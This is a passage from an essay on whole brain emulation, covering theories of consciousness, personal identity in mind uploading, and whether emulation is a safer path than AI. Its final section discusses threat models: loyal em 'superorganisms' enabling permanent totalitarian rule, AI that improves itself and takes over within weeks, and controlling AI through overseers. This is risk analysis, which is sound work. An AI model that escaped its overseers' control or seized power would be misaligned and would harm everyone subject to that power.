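The theory also implies that two procedures Chalmers treats alike could have different results. He allows the replacement devices to do the processing in the brain or to send signals to a computer elsewhere. Chips in the brain might preserve Φ, but a conventional computer would not. Supporters therefore have to accept that a patient who had the remote procedure could lose consciousness and still insist that nothing had happened, which Chalmers finds hard to believe.

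### Consciousness and life

Other theorists think the important thing about a brain is that it is alive. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth doubts that computation is enough for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more brain-like or life-like.

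An emulation would be very brain-like, but it wouldn't be alive in the sense relevant to consciousness. A living cell constantly uses energy to rebuild itself, and it dies if it stops. An emulation could model this process, but the model would not maintain the computer running it. In *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, Wang similarly argues that consciousness depends on energy-consuming processes in a particular physical system, so copying an abstract structure can't transfer it.

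All the conscious beings we know of are alive, which gives some support to biological theories of consciousness. But they also all have cells, evolved ancestors and a body they must look after, so we can't tell from this which of these features matters. Biological theorists still need to explain why metabolism would produce experience as well as keep a brain working. Functionalists likewise need to explain why information processing would produce experience.

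### The Copernican argument

Pober and Schwitzgebel accept that the neuron replacement argument fails, but they still think consciousness can exist in very different materials. They begin with life elsewhere. A species is "behaviorally sophisticated", in their terms, if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation. They assume, very conservatively, that only one galaxy in a billion ever produces a technological civilisation. With about a trillion galaxies in the observable universe, this gives:

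$$10^{12}\text{ galaxies}\times10^{-9}=1{,}000\text{ civilisations}$$

These species probably do not all share our chemistry. Life on Earth builds proteins from a standard set of 20 amino acids, but chemists have counted about $10^{54}$ possible sets, and a search of some of them found thousands that seem to work at least as well. In clouds of sulphuric acid, like those on Venus, life might use silicon where our cells use elements such as nitrogen and phosphorus.

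In the last step, Pober and Schwitzgebel apply the Copernican principle to minds. In cosmology, the principle is that astronomers shouldn't assume without evidence that Earth has a special position. If only 2% of behaviourally sophisticated species were conscious, humans would be strikingly lucky to be among them. If 20% were, that would be about 200 of the thousand, and it would be an odd coincidence if they all shared our chemistry. A sceptic could answer that only conscious beings can wonder about their luck, so the fact that we are conscious is little evidence of how common consciousness is.

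Even if the argument works, it gives only limited support to the idea that an emulation would be conscious. Its aliens evolved and are presumably alive, so Seth could accept that they are conscious and still deny that software is. Pober and Schwitzgebel themselves disagree about computers. Pober would assume that current chips can't support consciousness until someone gives a reason to think otherwise, while Schwitzgebel would keep an open mind about any material that can support sophisticated behaviour.

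They also grant that humanlike consciousness may require something very close to human biology. Their argument is about minds of any kind, including very strange ones. But Koene needs an emulation to continue one particular human's way of experiencing, and they find the critics of neuron replacement most persuasive on this point.

Schwitzgebel and Pober's earlier paper, *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (2024), held that the Copernican assumption doesn't extend to machines designed to imitate the outward signs of consciousness. In *Is It Really Conscious?*, Caplan points out that nobody thinks a book is conscious, even though a diary contains claims to have feelings and *War and Peace* expresses more complex feelings than a mouse ever could. This is a good reason not to trust words alone, but it applies less strongly to an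 emulation. An emulation would talk about pain because it reproduced the processes that make people talk about pain, not because someone had trained it to sound human.

### What Hanson and Koene stand to lose

Hanson's economic predictions depend only on how ems behave, so they would still hold if ems felt nothing. If people widely regarded ems as equipment, owners might not pay them, but this would hardly change the cost of labour because subsistence wages are already close to running costs. In *Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow thought that machines that do human-like work without consciousness were more likely than conscious ems.

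Fortnow also raised the possibility that, if consciousness depends on quantum entanglement, copying an em might destroy the original. Hanson's labour market would fail if ems needed that entanglement to do their work, because employers could not make many copies of a good worker. Otherwise, the only doubt would be whether ems were conscious.

Hanson's favourable view of the em world would not hold if ems were not conscious. In *Choices*, the chapter of *The Age of Em* that asks whether the scenario is good, he reports a study in which people judged distant futures mainly by how warm, honest and caring their inhabitants would be. Unconscious ems could behave in all these ways, but nobody would benefit from the kindness they showed one another.

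Hanson thinks ems would be conscious because scientists have taken brains apart and found only cells sending signals. Caplan quotes him on Econlib and replies that this assumes what Hanson needs to prove, that pain is nothing more than those signals. Hanson's observation is good evidence that signals explain why people say they are in pain, but it doesn't settle whether the same signals in a computer would hurt. When Caplan accused him of only pretending to avoid the philosophy, Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he used words like "people" because constant disclaimers would make the book unreadable. This fairly defends his wording, but it doesn't justify his view that ems' lives would be worth having.

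If emulations were not conscious, Koene's project would fail except in its smaller medical uses. A device that replaces a little damaged tissue could still help a patient whose remaining brain is conscious, but an unconscious whole-brain prosthesis would not preserve the patient's sense of self, as Koene requires. His tests might not reveal the failure, because an unconscious emulation would give the same answers about its sense of self as a conscious one. Gradual replacement would be no safer, because the patient would never ask the surgeon to stop, even if experience faded during the operation. If the emulation were conscious, whether the patient had survived would still be a separate question.

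### Treating emulations with caution

Researchers will face the ethical problem long before anyone emulates a human, because they plan to start with animals. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) treats the moral status of emulated animals as uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with real ones. In an interview with Gizmodo, Sandberg suggested it may be best to assume that an emulation has the same mental processes as the original. On that assumption, an experiment that would need a strong justification and pain relief in a living mouse would also need them in an emulated mouse.

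Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes his example of pinching an emulated mouse's tail, which he thought would express the same cruel impulse as pinching a real one. That gives researchers a reason not to do it even if the emulation feels nothing. The possibility that it feels pain is a much stronger reason, especially since researchers can use a program to repeat an experiment millions of times.

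The analogy is least helpful for emulations that go wrong. A faulty model of a healthy mouse might be in a state a healthy mouse is never in, such as continuous pain, and if the fault also affected its movements, its behaviour might not show this. On Sandberg's assumption, some of the imperfect human emulations that worry Koene could be damaged people, and deleting or pausing them would need the same justification as doing the equivalent to a patient.

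Sandberg's rule is meant for a period of uncertainty, but that period may never end. In a comment on Fortnow's review, Hanson wrote that without new physics we will never learn more about which systems are really conscious, only which ones act as if they think they are. Caution in a laboratory means running fewer painful experiments and getting some results later, which is still a fairly small sacrifice. The choice is much harder if ems compete with humans for resources, because it would be a moral disaster either to ignore the interests of a trillion conscious ems or to sacrifice human lives for a trillion machines that feel nothing.

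## Whether an emulation would be the same person, from 2010 on

Suppose a laboratory scans Ann's brain, destroying it, and then starts two emulations from the same scan, Ann East and Ann West, in different buildings. Each has Ann's memories and believes she is Ann. Even if both are conscious, Ann may not have survived.

Chalmers argues that sharing a person's organisation may be enough to have experiences like theirs, but not to be that person. He gives the example of a perfect twin of Ann, who matches her molecule for molecule and has the same kind of experiences. If someone kills Ann and spares her twin, Ann is still dead.

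### What has to continue

On biological theories, a person lasts only as long as a particular brain or living body does. Ann therefore died in the scanner, no matter how many emulations the laboratory starts, and Ann East and Ann West are new people who remember her life.

*Personal Identity and Uploading* (Walker, 2011) tests this view with a thought experiment. Aliens tell you that you will have a massive stroke within twelve hours. They can make a replica of you with healthy arteries, but only one of the two bodies may live. Walker stipulates that you choose purely selfishly and would rather live with the brain damage than die. Most people he asked chose the replica, which under these conditions suggests that they expected to wake up as it. But the poll was informal, and some people may have been thinking of their families despite the instructions.

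On psychological theories, a later person is Ann if her memories, beliefs and personality depend on Ann's in the right way. A single emulation would qualify. Two emulations create what Olson, in *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism*, calls the branching problem. Both came from Ann in the same way, so if one is Ann, the other must be too:

$$\text{Ann}=\text{Ann East},\quad \text{Ann}=\text{Ann West}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{Ann East}=\text{Ann West}$$

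But Ann East can be asleep while Ann West is at work, so they can't be one person.

Many psychological theorists respond by adding a non-branching condition, under which Ann survives only if exactly one later person continues her psychology. She would then survive if the laboratory started Ann East alone, but not if it also started Ann West, even though Ann East would be exactly the same in both cases. Olson considers this arbitrary. He also points out that if Martians secretly scanned a healthy person and ran the copy, the condition implies that the person would cease to exist mid-sentence and be replaced by someone new with the same body and memories.

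Defenders of uploading could add that whoever keeps the original brain is the original person. That gives the sensible answer about the Martians, but it makes biological continuity decisive in that case, even though these defenders have said that people can survive without it.

### Surviving as two people

Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) strongly influenced Chalmers, accepted that a person who divides is identical to neither of the resulting people, but denied that this is as bad as death. He thought that what matters is psychological continuity, part of what he called relation R, and Ann has this relation to both emulations. If waking up as Ann East alone would have been good for her, it is hard to see why Ann West's existence should make it a disaster.

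Walker also tries to explain how both emulations could be Ann. Shakespeare's manuscript of *Hamlet* has disappeared, but the play survives in every printed copy. Philosophers call the play a type and each copy a token. Walker thinks people are both types and tokens, so the original token of Ann ended in the scanner, but the type survives in two new tokens. This explains why people might refuse a teleporter that only saves them three weeks' travel to Mars but accept being replaced by a replica if the alternative were a stroke. They lose a token either way, but only avoiding the stroke is worth that loss.

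Ann mainly wants to know whether she will have any experiences tomorrow, and the comparison with *Hamlet* leaves this out because a play has no experiences to lose. If experiences belong only to tokens, the survival of her type may not comfort her much.

Michael Cerullo and Keith Wiley argue that identity can branch. On their view, Ann's life continues in both emulations. Each is Ann, but neither is the other, so "the same person" can't follow the ordinary logic of identity. In an article for Carboncopies, Wiley bases identity on a person's present memories and doesn't require a continuous stream of consciousness.

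Olson objects to any view on which the right information is enough to bring a person back. Suppose one society wants to bring Wittgenstein back from an old brain scan, while another wants only a replica to question, to spare the man himself. Both would have to do the same thing. Olson takes it as indisputable that an original differs from a copy. Supporters of branching can reply that this is true of stones and statues but not of people. If they are right, the second society can't spare Wittgenstein by making a replica.

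### Chalmers's arguments for and against survival

Chalmers gives one argument for each side. The pessimistic argument begins with a scan that leaves Ann unharmed. It seems natural to call the resulting emulation a copy of her. If the emulation isn't Ann while her brain survives, destroying her brain shouldn't turn it into her, so a destructive scan kills her.

One reply is that a person survives as their closest continuer. The emulation would be that continuer only if the brain no longer existed. On this view, Ann's survival depends on what happens to something else, and the theory gives no reason to pick Ann East over Ann West, since they are equally close. Chalmers thinks optimists do better to compare the scan to an operation that puts the two halves of a brain into separate bodies. They can then say that Ann survives as both of the resulting people.

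The optimistic argument begins with gradual replacement. Each month, surgeons replace 1% of Ann's brain with circuits that do the same job. If $A_n$ is the person after $n$ months, it is hard to believe that any one operation replaces her with somebody else, so:

$$A_0=A_1=A_2=\dots=A_{100}$$

Ann has therefore survived the replacement of her whole brain. The surgeons could do the same replacement in hours, then minutes, then seconds. If she survives each of these, it is hard to see why she wouldn't survive having her whole brain replaced at once, which is very similar to a destructive scan.

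Chalmers prefers to say that the intermediate stages matter, though a pessimist could say that Ann survives to a smaller degree after each operation. A ship remains the same ship if its planks are replaced one at a time, but a duplicate built from scratch is a new ship.

He leans towards optimism but would hesitate before a destructive scan. He is more confident about gradual replacement, because Ann could stay conscious throughout. He considers a continuous stream of consciousness an extremely strong reason to say that a person has survived.

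Philosophers disagree about the closely related case of teletransportation, which destroys a body and rebuilds it from new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31% the view that the person dies. Among those with a psychological view of identity the split was 67% to 22%, and among those with a biological view it was 12% to 70%.

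In *Who am I + What am I*, Kurzweil shows that the optimistic argument also works in reverse. If copying someone and destroying the original is fatal, and gradual replacement has the same end result, then gradual replacement is fatal too. But human bodies constantly replace their matter. Anyone who thinks a destructive scan kills a person but this ordinary replacement doesn't has to find a relevant difference.

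### Gradual and destructive transfer

Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider propose one such difference. Things normally move along a continuous path, but after a destructive scan Ann would have to get from her skull to a computer without passing through the places between. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene, 2015) quotes them calling this motion "oddly discontinuous". Ann's case strengthens the objection, because she would have to jump to two places at once.

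Wiley and Koene answer that gradual replacement also involves jumps. An artificial neuron can't occupy the same space as the cell it replaces, so each function moves roughly 10 to 100 micrometres. For 86 billion neurons, the total distance is:

$$86\times10^{9}\times(10\text{ to }100)\times10^{-6}\text{ m}\approx860\text{ to }8{,}600\text{ km}$$

Wiley and Koene add up the small distances involved in replacing Ann's brain piece by piece, and ask why a few metres across a room should matter by comparison. But the total is misleading, because her brain as a whole stays in her skull throughout the replacement. If a billion people each take one step, nobody has crossed a continent. Wiley and Koene have a better reply to Corabi and Schneider, whose objection assumes that Ann is a thing that occupies a place. They treat her mind as something a brain or computer can instantiate, which has no location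 and so doesn't need to travel.

Wiley and Koene also argue that the speed of replacement can't determine whether a person survives. Replacing a whole brain at 10,000 neurons a second takes about 100 days, and at a million a second it takes about one. If Ann survives the slow procedure but not an instant one, either some tiny increase in speed kills her or faster procedures preserve less of her. Both seem strange to them because they assume that every procedure, including the destructive scan, produces an identical artificial brain.

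Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, replies that an object's history matters as well as the end result. A tree survives the gradual replacement of its cells, but replacing every cell at once would produce a new tree. He explains the difference by immanent causation, in which an object's earlier states cause its later ones from within. Gradual replacement involves a great deal of this causation, while sudden replacement involves little or none. After a destructive scan, Ann's brain still affects the emulation, but only through a scanner and a stored file.

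Weber shows that someone can consistently accept gradual replacement but refuse a scan. It is less clear why Ann should care which route the information takes if she ends up with the same memories and character. Immanent causation comes in degrees, so Weber still has to say how much is enough, though the same question arises for trees.

The views differ as follows:

| View | One emulation after a destructive scan | Two emulations after a destructive scan | Gradual replacement |
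|---|---|---|---|
| Biological continuity | Ann dies | Ann dies | Ann dies, at the latest when no living tissue is left |
| Psychological continuity without branching | Ann survives | Ann dies | Ann survives |
| Parfit | What matters continues | What matters continues twice | What matters continues |
| Walker | Type survives, token ends | Type survives in two tokens | Type survives; token may survive if a body can outlast its original parts |
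| Branching identity | Ann survives | Ann survives as both | Ann survives |
| Weber | Ann dies | Ann dies | Ann survives |

Gradual replacement is at least as good as a destructive scan on all of these views, and better on some. Someone who can't decide between the views therefore has a reason to prefer gradual replacement, if the surgery is equally safe. That condition is demanding, because billions of replacements could damage the brain.

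Koene had long been undecided about whether continuity matters, according to *SIM video podcast interview with Dr Randal A Koene*, a summary of a December 2011 conversation. Max More's doctoral work on the self then persuaded him that a disruptive procedure might make a difference. He also prefers continuity because engineers can check a stepwise transfer as they go, and he described the best outcome as a transfer carried out in the living brain.

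Koene's later paper with Wiley treats the two methods as equally good or bad for survival, which removes most of the philosophical reason but does not affect the practical one. Some tension remains in his account of what people want to save. The patterns of mind he wants to preserve could survive in any number of copies, but Ann can reasonably ask whether the future experiences he also values will be hers.

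If staying the same person requires strict continuity, changing hardware would be a problem even after a successful upload. IEET's *Substrate Independence 101* compares pausing a mind and sending it to another computer to brain death, because the parts of the mind stop affecting one another. On this view, Ann East would need another gradual replacement whenever she changed hardware. But brain activity also stops in some people who nearly drown, and few would say that a different person wakes up, although those patients keep the same brain.

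### Agar's wager

The philosopher Nicholas Agar, in a chapter of Blackford and Broderick's collection, argues that uploading is imprudent even if it will probably work. He calls the argument Searle's Wager because it starts from Searle's doubt that computers can be conscious. Doubts about identity lead to the same calculation. If Ann uploads and doesn't survive, she loses the rest of her life. If she survives, she gains only the difference between an uploaded life and the biological life she gave up.

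Let $B$ be the value to Ann of staying biological, $U$ the value of an uploaded life, and $p$ the probability that she survives the upload and is conscious. If death counts as zero, she should upload only if:

$$pU>B,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{B}{U}$$

Some invented values show how much the answer can vary:

| Ann's situation | $B$ | $U$ | Probability she needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy; uploaded life slightly better | 100 | 110 | 91% |
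| Healthy; uploaded life ten times better | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Close to death | 1 | 110 | 1% |

In the first case, a 90% chance of success isn't enough, because the expected value is 99, which is less than a certain 100. The chance of success may also be lower than it seems. If Ann is 90% sure that the emulation will work, 90% sure that a working one would be conscious, and 90% sure that a conscious one would be her, then $p=0.9^3\approx73\%$.

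Because the loss is total in all three cases, the result depends on how much better an uploaded life would be than the alternative. Agar thinks it may be only modestly better, or even worse. By the time anyone can upload, medicine may offer biological people much longer lives, which would also give them more to lose.

Supporters of uploading expect far larger gains. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* describes hopes that back-ups would remove most causes of death and that machine intelligence could far exceed biological intelligence. If the supporters are right, Ann should accept quite poor odds.

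Even then, she might do better to wait. Suppose $B=50$, $U=1{,}000$ and $p=50\%$. Uploading now has an expected value of 500. If Ann lives out her biological life first, and a late scan is 95% as likely to succeed, she can expect:

$$50+0.95\times500=525$$

Waiting is better as long as the late scan keeps more than 90% of its chance of success. Damien Broderick warns in his introduction to the collection that senility or disease might destroy too many brain cells first, so a person with early dementia could have good reason to be scanned sooner. Agar's argument therefore applies much more strongly to healthy people than to the dying.

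Parfit's view also weakens the wager. If psychological continuity is what matters, Ann need not worry that a conscious emulation with her memories and character might not be her. She still has to worry about whether the emulation will be conscious and whether Parfit is right.

### Ending a spur

Suppose an em named Ann East makes a spur, a short-lived copy of herself, at nine in the morning. The spur works until five and then ends, which saves the cost of running her any longer. Hanson expects ems to see this as no worse than forgetting a day, much as someone might forget a party.

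The comparison isn't exact. Someone who wakes with no memory of a party may still have a hangover or a new bruise, because the person who was at the party is the one who wakes up. Nothing the spur feels during the day affects Ann East, except through the finished work. Parfit discussed a closer case, in which sleeping pills leave someone awake for an hour but erase all memory of the second half, so the person's thoughts during that half-hour are lost, like the spur's. People who take such a pill don't usually think they are about to die, but they expect the same brain to wake up in the morning.

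The theories also differ on spurs. Under a strict non-branching condition, Ann East would cease to exist every time she made one. On a view like Weber's, the spur would probably be a new individual, and its end would be a death, however short its life. Walker's view suits Hanson best. Walker says he would mind the theft of a copy of *Hamlet* he bought yesterday less than the theft of one he had owned since university. By the same reasoning, the loss of a spur is small after eight hours, but not after ten subjective years in which it has made its own friends.

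Hanson's selection argument explains well why this relaxed attitude would spread, but it doesn't justify the attitude. It would spread just as well if every spur's end were a death, so widespread agreement among ems would be very weak evidence that the attitude was right.

Broderick predicts that people who believe they will survive uploading will buy the service, and that their emulations will share the belief because they share the memories and dispositions. He calls the philosophical question "moot" in a sense. It may be moot for a forecaster, but it still matters to someone deciding whether to be scanned.

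Parfit's argument could give an em a better justification for the relaxed attitude. If he is right that identity is not what matters, an em needn't be mistaken in caring about Ann's projects and memories but little about which copy carries them on. This justification would hold even if the attitude were rare, but it wouldn't settle how to treat a spur that agreed to end at five and, shortly before then, wants to go on. That spur's wishes would be no less important if selection made such cases uncommon.

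If most scanned people refused to make spurs, Hanson's economy could still have plenty of them. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 scanned people refuse and run 1,000 long-lived copies each, while the other ten agree and run a million copies each. The willing clans then make up:

$$\frac{10\times1{,}000{,}000}{10\times1{,}000{,}000+990\times1{,}000}\approx91\%$$

of all ems. The refusal of 99% of the originals would mainly change who the workers were. Employers would have a serious problem only if nearly everyone refused or the willing clans couldn't learn the necessary skills. They would then have to keep paying for copies after the work was done, perhaps by retiring them at a very slow speed. The early refusals would also be better evidence of how people in general regard the end of a spur than the near-unanimity of ems descended from the few who agreed.

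Refusing the scan itself would do the most damage to the balance among minds that Koene hopes for. If most people regard a destructive scan as death, they will stay biological, and the few who accept it could fill the world with their copies. A safe gradual transfer might persuade many more people to take part.

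## Whether emulation is a safer route than AI, from 2008 on

People who don't want to be uploaded may still want emulation to succeed, because it might be a less dangerous way to build powerful machines than designing an AI. An AI's developers have to give it good goals, and Koene doubted that such goals would stay fixed. An em would start with the goals of the person it came from. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), a report on a meeting near Oxford, describes the hoped-for result as software that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains."

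An unmodified em would also have familiar abilities. It might think faster than a human, but it would make human mistakes and find the same kinds of problem hard. Outsiders could probably track the technology's progress. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and between 1,500 and 4,000 workers at the peak. A project that large would be hard to hide, and a working mouse emulation would probably come first.

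*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of a plan by the researcher David Dalrymple, adds a more direct benefit. If researchers who work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) became ems, they could do years of work in months, while the AI they were worried about was still under development.

### Groups of loyal copies

Human motives vary widely, and copying could make rare ones common. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman argued that competition would favour what he called superorganisms, groups of related ems whose members willingly die for the group's aims.

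The first advantage is productivity. A group could save an em's state when it is working best, run a copy for each short job, and delete the copy when the job is done. Shulman thought this could multiply output several times for jobs that take less than an hour. The group could also teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, make the next generation from the best performers, and delete the rest. It could test changes to the emulation software in the same way, although most changes would leave the ems impaired or mentally ill. Ems who care mainly about their own survival would resist these practices.

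Copying also makes loyalty easier to check. All copies of one saved state begin with the same motives, so testers can put some through staged situations, inspect their software, and apply the results to the rest. If the group replaces each copy after a short time, the copy's values have little chance to drift.

Shulman thought some people already had suitable values. Someone who shares Parfit's view of survival may not mind deletion if a similar copy carries on. A soldier willing to die for her country might do it a hundred million times, as long as other copies could take up her life's projects. Even an em who cares only about her own future copies has a reason to make them loyal to one another. An em who makes two copies and cares about them equally will usually get more of what she wants if they care equally about each other.

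Once wages are near subsistence, even a modest lead in productivity lets a superorganism outbid other ems for hardware. A government could ban the practice, but its economy might then fall behind. Suppose two countries start out equal, and one doubles its output every four weeks while the other takes five. After a year, the ratio between them is:

$$\frac{2^{52/4}}{2^{52/5}}=2^{2.6}\approx6$$

Shulman's most alarming example is a war in which the side that strikes first destroys its enemy but loses 90% of its own population to retaliation. Ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death, but a superorganism could treat the loss as routine deletion and rebuild with captured resources. Regaining its old size would take 3.3 doublings, or about 13 weeks if its population doubles every four weeks. Fear of retaliation would therefore deter a superorganism much less than it would deter ordinary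 people.

A government could also staff its army and police with copies of one tested em, perhaps with an officer for every resident. Shulman noted that this could stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or protect a liberal constitution, but it could also make a totalitarian state permanent. Rival governments could enforce treaties by each contributing copies to joint inspection teams. The inspectors would regularly return to an earlier saved state so that they could not take military secrets home. He concluded that ems make it easier for a single authority to take control of the world, which would reduce the danger of uncontrolled competition but increase the danger of permanent rule by someone with bad values. He recommended selecting and testing the first ems very carefully.

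Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that evolution and human organisations both produce strong loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones. A group that runs only brief copies of one em would innovate less, because copies that adapt to different jobs can't easily merge what they have learned into one mind. Selecting for extreme loyalty might also make ems less mentally agile. He thought property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains Shulman described, since an em can agree before copying itself that a copy's life will end when it can no longer pay its way. He accepted that ems copied from the same highly trained worker would coordinate a little better than strangers.

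This is a good answer about ordinary business, where courts can enforce contracts and innovation matters. It is less convincing about armies and police, because no court can restrain whoever controls them and their work depends less on innovation. A superorganism that can seize power from the governments that enforce firms' contracts is dangerous even if it doesn't outperform every firm.

### Emulation first, then AI

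Nick Bostrom, who wrote the 2008 roadmap with Sandberg, had other doubts about whether emulation would be safer. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, he predicted that crude emulation would arrive before faithful emulation and produce "a distorted human-ish mind." He expected efforts to emulate brains to yield brain-inspired AI even before that.

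Bostrom discussed the matter more fully in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists his replies to the usual arguments for emulation. People understand human abilities, but they would know much less about a modified em, and engineers can design an AI to be easy to understand. Copying someone's values may require a more accurate emulation than copying their ability to do a job, and humans often behave badly anyway. Emulation might bring slower change than AI, giving people more time to respond, but it would also make several rival powers more likely to emerge, which he considered dangerous.

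Emulation would not prevent AI either. Anna Salamon made this point in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman. She said that emulation was not a stable resting point but might help people build safe AI. The world would have to survive the arrival of ems and then the arrival of AI.

Bostrom saw several reasons why AI might be less dangerous if ems came first. A new AI would have less of an advantage over ems than over humans, because ems would already be fast and numerous. The AI should also be easier to control if its overseers' abilities are closer to its own. The group leading in emulation might be far enough ahead to develop AI without rushing. He concluded that emulation would probably reduce the risk from the first transition, but that the combined risk of both transitions was unclear.

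Let $a$ be the risk of catastrophe if AI comes first, $e$ the risk from the arrival of ems, and $b$ the risk from AI that arrives after them. Two transitions are safer than one if:

$$1-(1-e)(1-b)<a$$

Suppose $a$ is 30% and $e$ is 10%. If ems' help halves the risk from AI, so that $b$ is 15%, the combined risk is:

$$1-0.9\times0.85=23.5\%$$

Emulation is then the safer route. If ems reduce the risk from AI only to 25%, the total risk is 32.5%, and going straight to AI is safer. The break-even value of $b$ is about 22%, so in this example ems have to remove more than a quarter of the danger from AI to make up for the danger they add.

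The calculation assumes that a programme to develop emulation succeeds in producing it first. Suppose it might instead lead to brain-inspired AI, which arrives early and carries a 40% risk because people have had less time to prepare. If $q$ is the chance that emulation comes first and $b$ is 15%, the overall risk is:

$$23.5\%\times q+40\%\times(1-q)$$

If the programme has a 50% chance of producing emulation first, the risk is about 32%, which is higher than the 30% risk without the programme. The programme reduces the risk only if that chance is above 61%.

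*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* is very pessimistic about those odds. It accepts that a true human emulation would be worth its risks, but argues that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problem would do harm, because AI companies could use partial results, such as a model of how a neuron changes over hours or days. The post judges it impractical to keep the results secret, because a large project would probably leak. It also judges it impractical to copy brains without understanding them, because researchers have to build and test partial models to find out whether their methods work.

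Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports a discussion in which Koene and Sandberg concluded instead that emulation research wouldn't necessarily help AI much, since it need not reveal the algorithms behind intelligence. One reply to the net-harmful post also singled out whole-brain connectomics as work that could reduce the danger overall.

So far the evidence supports Koene and Sandberg. Even the net-harmful post's author believes that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI, but attributes this to how little neuroscience has achieved. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. This estimate is reassuring about a small programme, but it is much weaker evidence about one large enough to come close to a human emulation, the only kind that could provide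 the safety benefits.

### Which technology arrives last

Emulation needs cheap computers, detailed scans and good models of brain cells, the three technologies Hanson lists. Sandberg's 2014 model of when emulation might arrive uses similar requirements, plus a project with enough money to buy the computers. How suddenly emulations appear depends largely on which technology is last to become good enough.

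If sufficiently powerful computers are the last technology emulation needs, the first em runs slowly on a machine that costs far more than a human worker. As computing gets cheaper, people can estimate when ems will begin to compete for jobs. This gives governments time to pass laws and workers time to save or invest.

If scanning or cell modeling is the last technology to be ready, computers may already be cheap enough to run an em for less than a human's wage. As soon as researchers solve the remaining problem, computer owners can run many ems, perhaps at high speed. Bostrom and others call this already available computing power a hardware overhang.

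It also matters which of those two technologies arrives last. If cell models are last, laboratories may already have scans of many people, who could all become ems at about the same time. If scanning is last, the first few people scanned could fill the waiting computers with their copies before anyone else had a chance, so their values would matter a great deal.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They also suggested, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since more ems would exist at the start. These recommendations can conflict, because scanning first leaves the cell models until last, and a large hardware overhang will build up if those models take decades.

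Current estimates suggest that computers would be the last technology only if the other two were ready fairly soon. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts the cost of running one human emulation in real time at about $40,000 an hour, using the equivalent of 20,000 high-end AI processors. It compares this with $200 an hour for a senior professional, so the cost would have to fall 200-fold. On the 2008 roadmap's two trends for the price of computing, that takes:

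$$\log_{10}200\times3.7\approx8.5\text{ years}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\log_{10}200\times6.4\approx14.7\text{ years}$$

Saad (2025) notes that detailed human emulations may not be feasible for decades. After 30 years, even the slower trend would bring the cost below a dollar an hour. If computing keeps getting cheaper at these rates, the most likely path to emulation therefore also brings the most abrupt change.

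Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed in their 2008 debate about what would transform the world first. As Haggstrom (2013) describes it, Hanson expected ems to change the economy quickly, while Yudkowsky gave more weight to an AI that improves itself and takes over within weeks or hours. But they agreed that emulation could arrive suddenly. Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology* quotes an exchange in which Yudkowsky described a sharp quality threshold, below which an emulation works badly and above which it works well. Hanson answered "Exactly" when Yudkowsky said this would cause a "centralized economic shock".

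In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson calls ems "an all-or-nothing tech" and expects them to displace almost all human workers over a short period. A model of half a brain's functions can't do half of all jobs, so the technology earns little until it is nearly complete. Completing it causes a shock only if hardware is already cheap. If computers are the last required technology to mature, the first ems will run on machines that hardly anyone can afford, and the economic effects will come later as prices fall. Even then, the change could be quick by historical standards. At the 2023 workshop, Hanson predicted that the transition to an em economy would take less than a decade.

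Eckersley and Sandberg also argued that the danger depends on computer security. They thought emulation is comparatively safe if owners can reliably protect their processing time. If attackers can easily steal it, they can run their own ems on other people's machines, and the balance of power between countries becomes less stable. Whether researchers should publish their methods and software also depends on security. Openness helps if computers can be made secure, because no single group gets a monopoly, but it is dangerous if they can't. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favoured openness.

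### Faster, less faithful emulations

By 2023 many researchers expected powerful AI much sooner than they had when the roadmap appeared. That May, the thirty people at the Foresight Institute workshop discussed whether a concerted effort could get emulation ready in time. The workshop's report names three conditions for this strategy: AI must not be extremely close, more effort must be able to speed up emulation greatly, and the rush must not create other serious risks or ethical problems.

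Some of the proposals were very ambitious. Robert McIntyre, of the brain-preservation company Nectome, suggested that a human upload might be possible within five years, and that scanning every synapse could take a year and cost less than $100 million. In the 2026 estimate, the microscope parts alone cost $1 billion to $2 billion. Dalrymple proposed using AI to work out cell details that a destructive scan doesn't show. The field's resources were much smaller. The workshop's three winning projects received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000.

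One group at the workshop proposed a "lo-fi" mouse upload costing about $10 million. Researchers would record video and audio throughout a mouse's life and train an artificial neural network to behave as the mouse did, using what is known about the brain's wiring to limit the network's possible designs. They would then check the network against a scan of the mouse's connectome, and compare the network's responses to new tasks with those of the living mouse at two years old. The group hoped to copy the mouse without first fully understanding how its brain worked. Participants ranked the idea sixth of eight.

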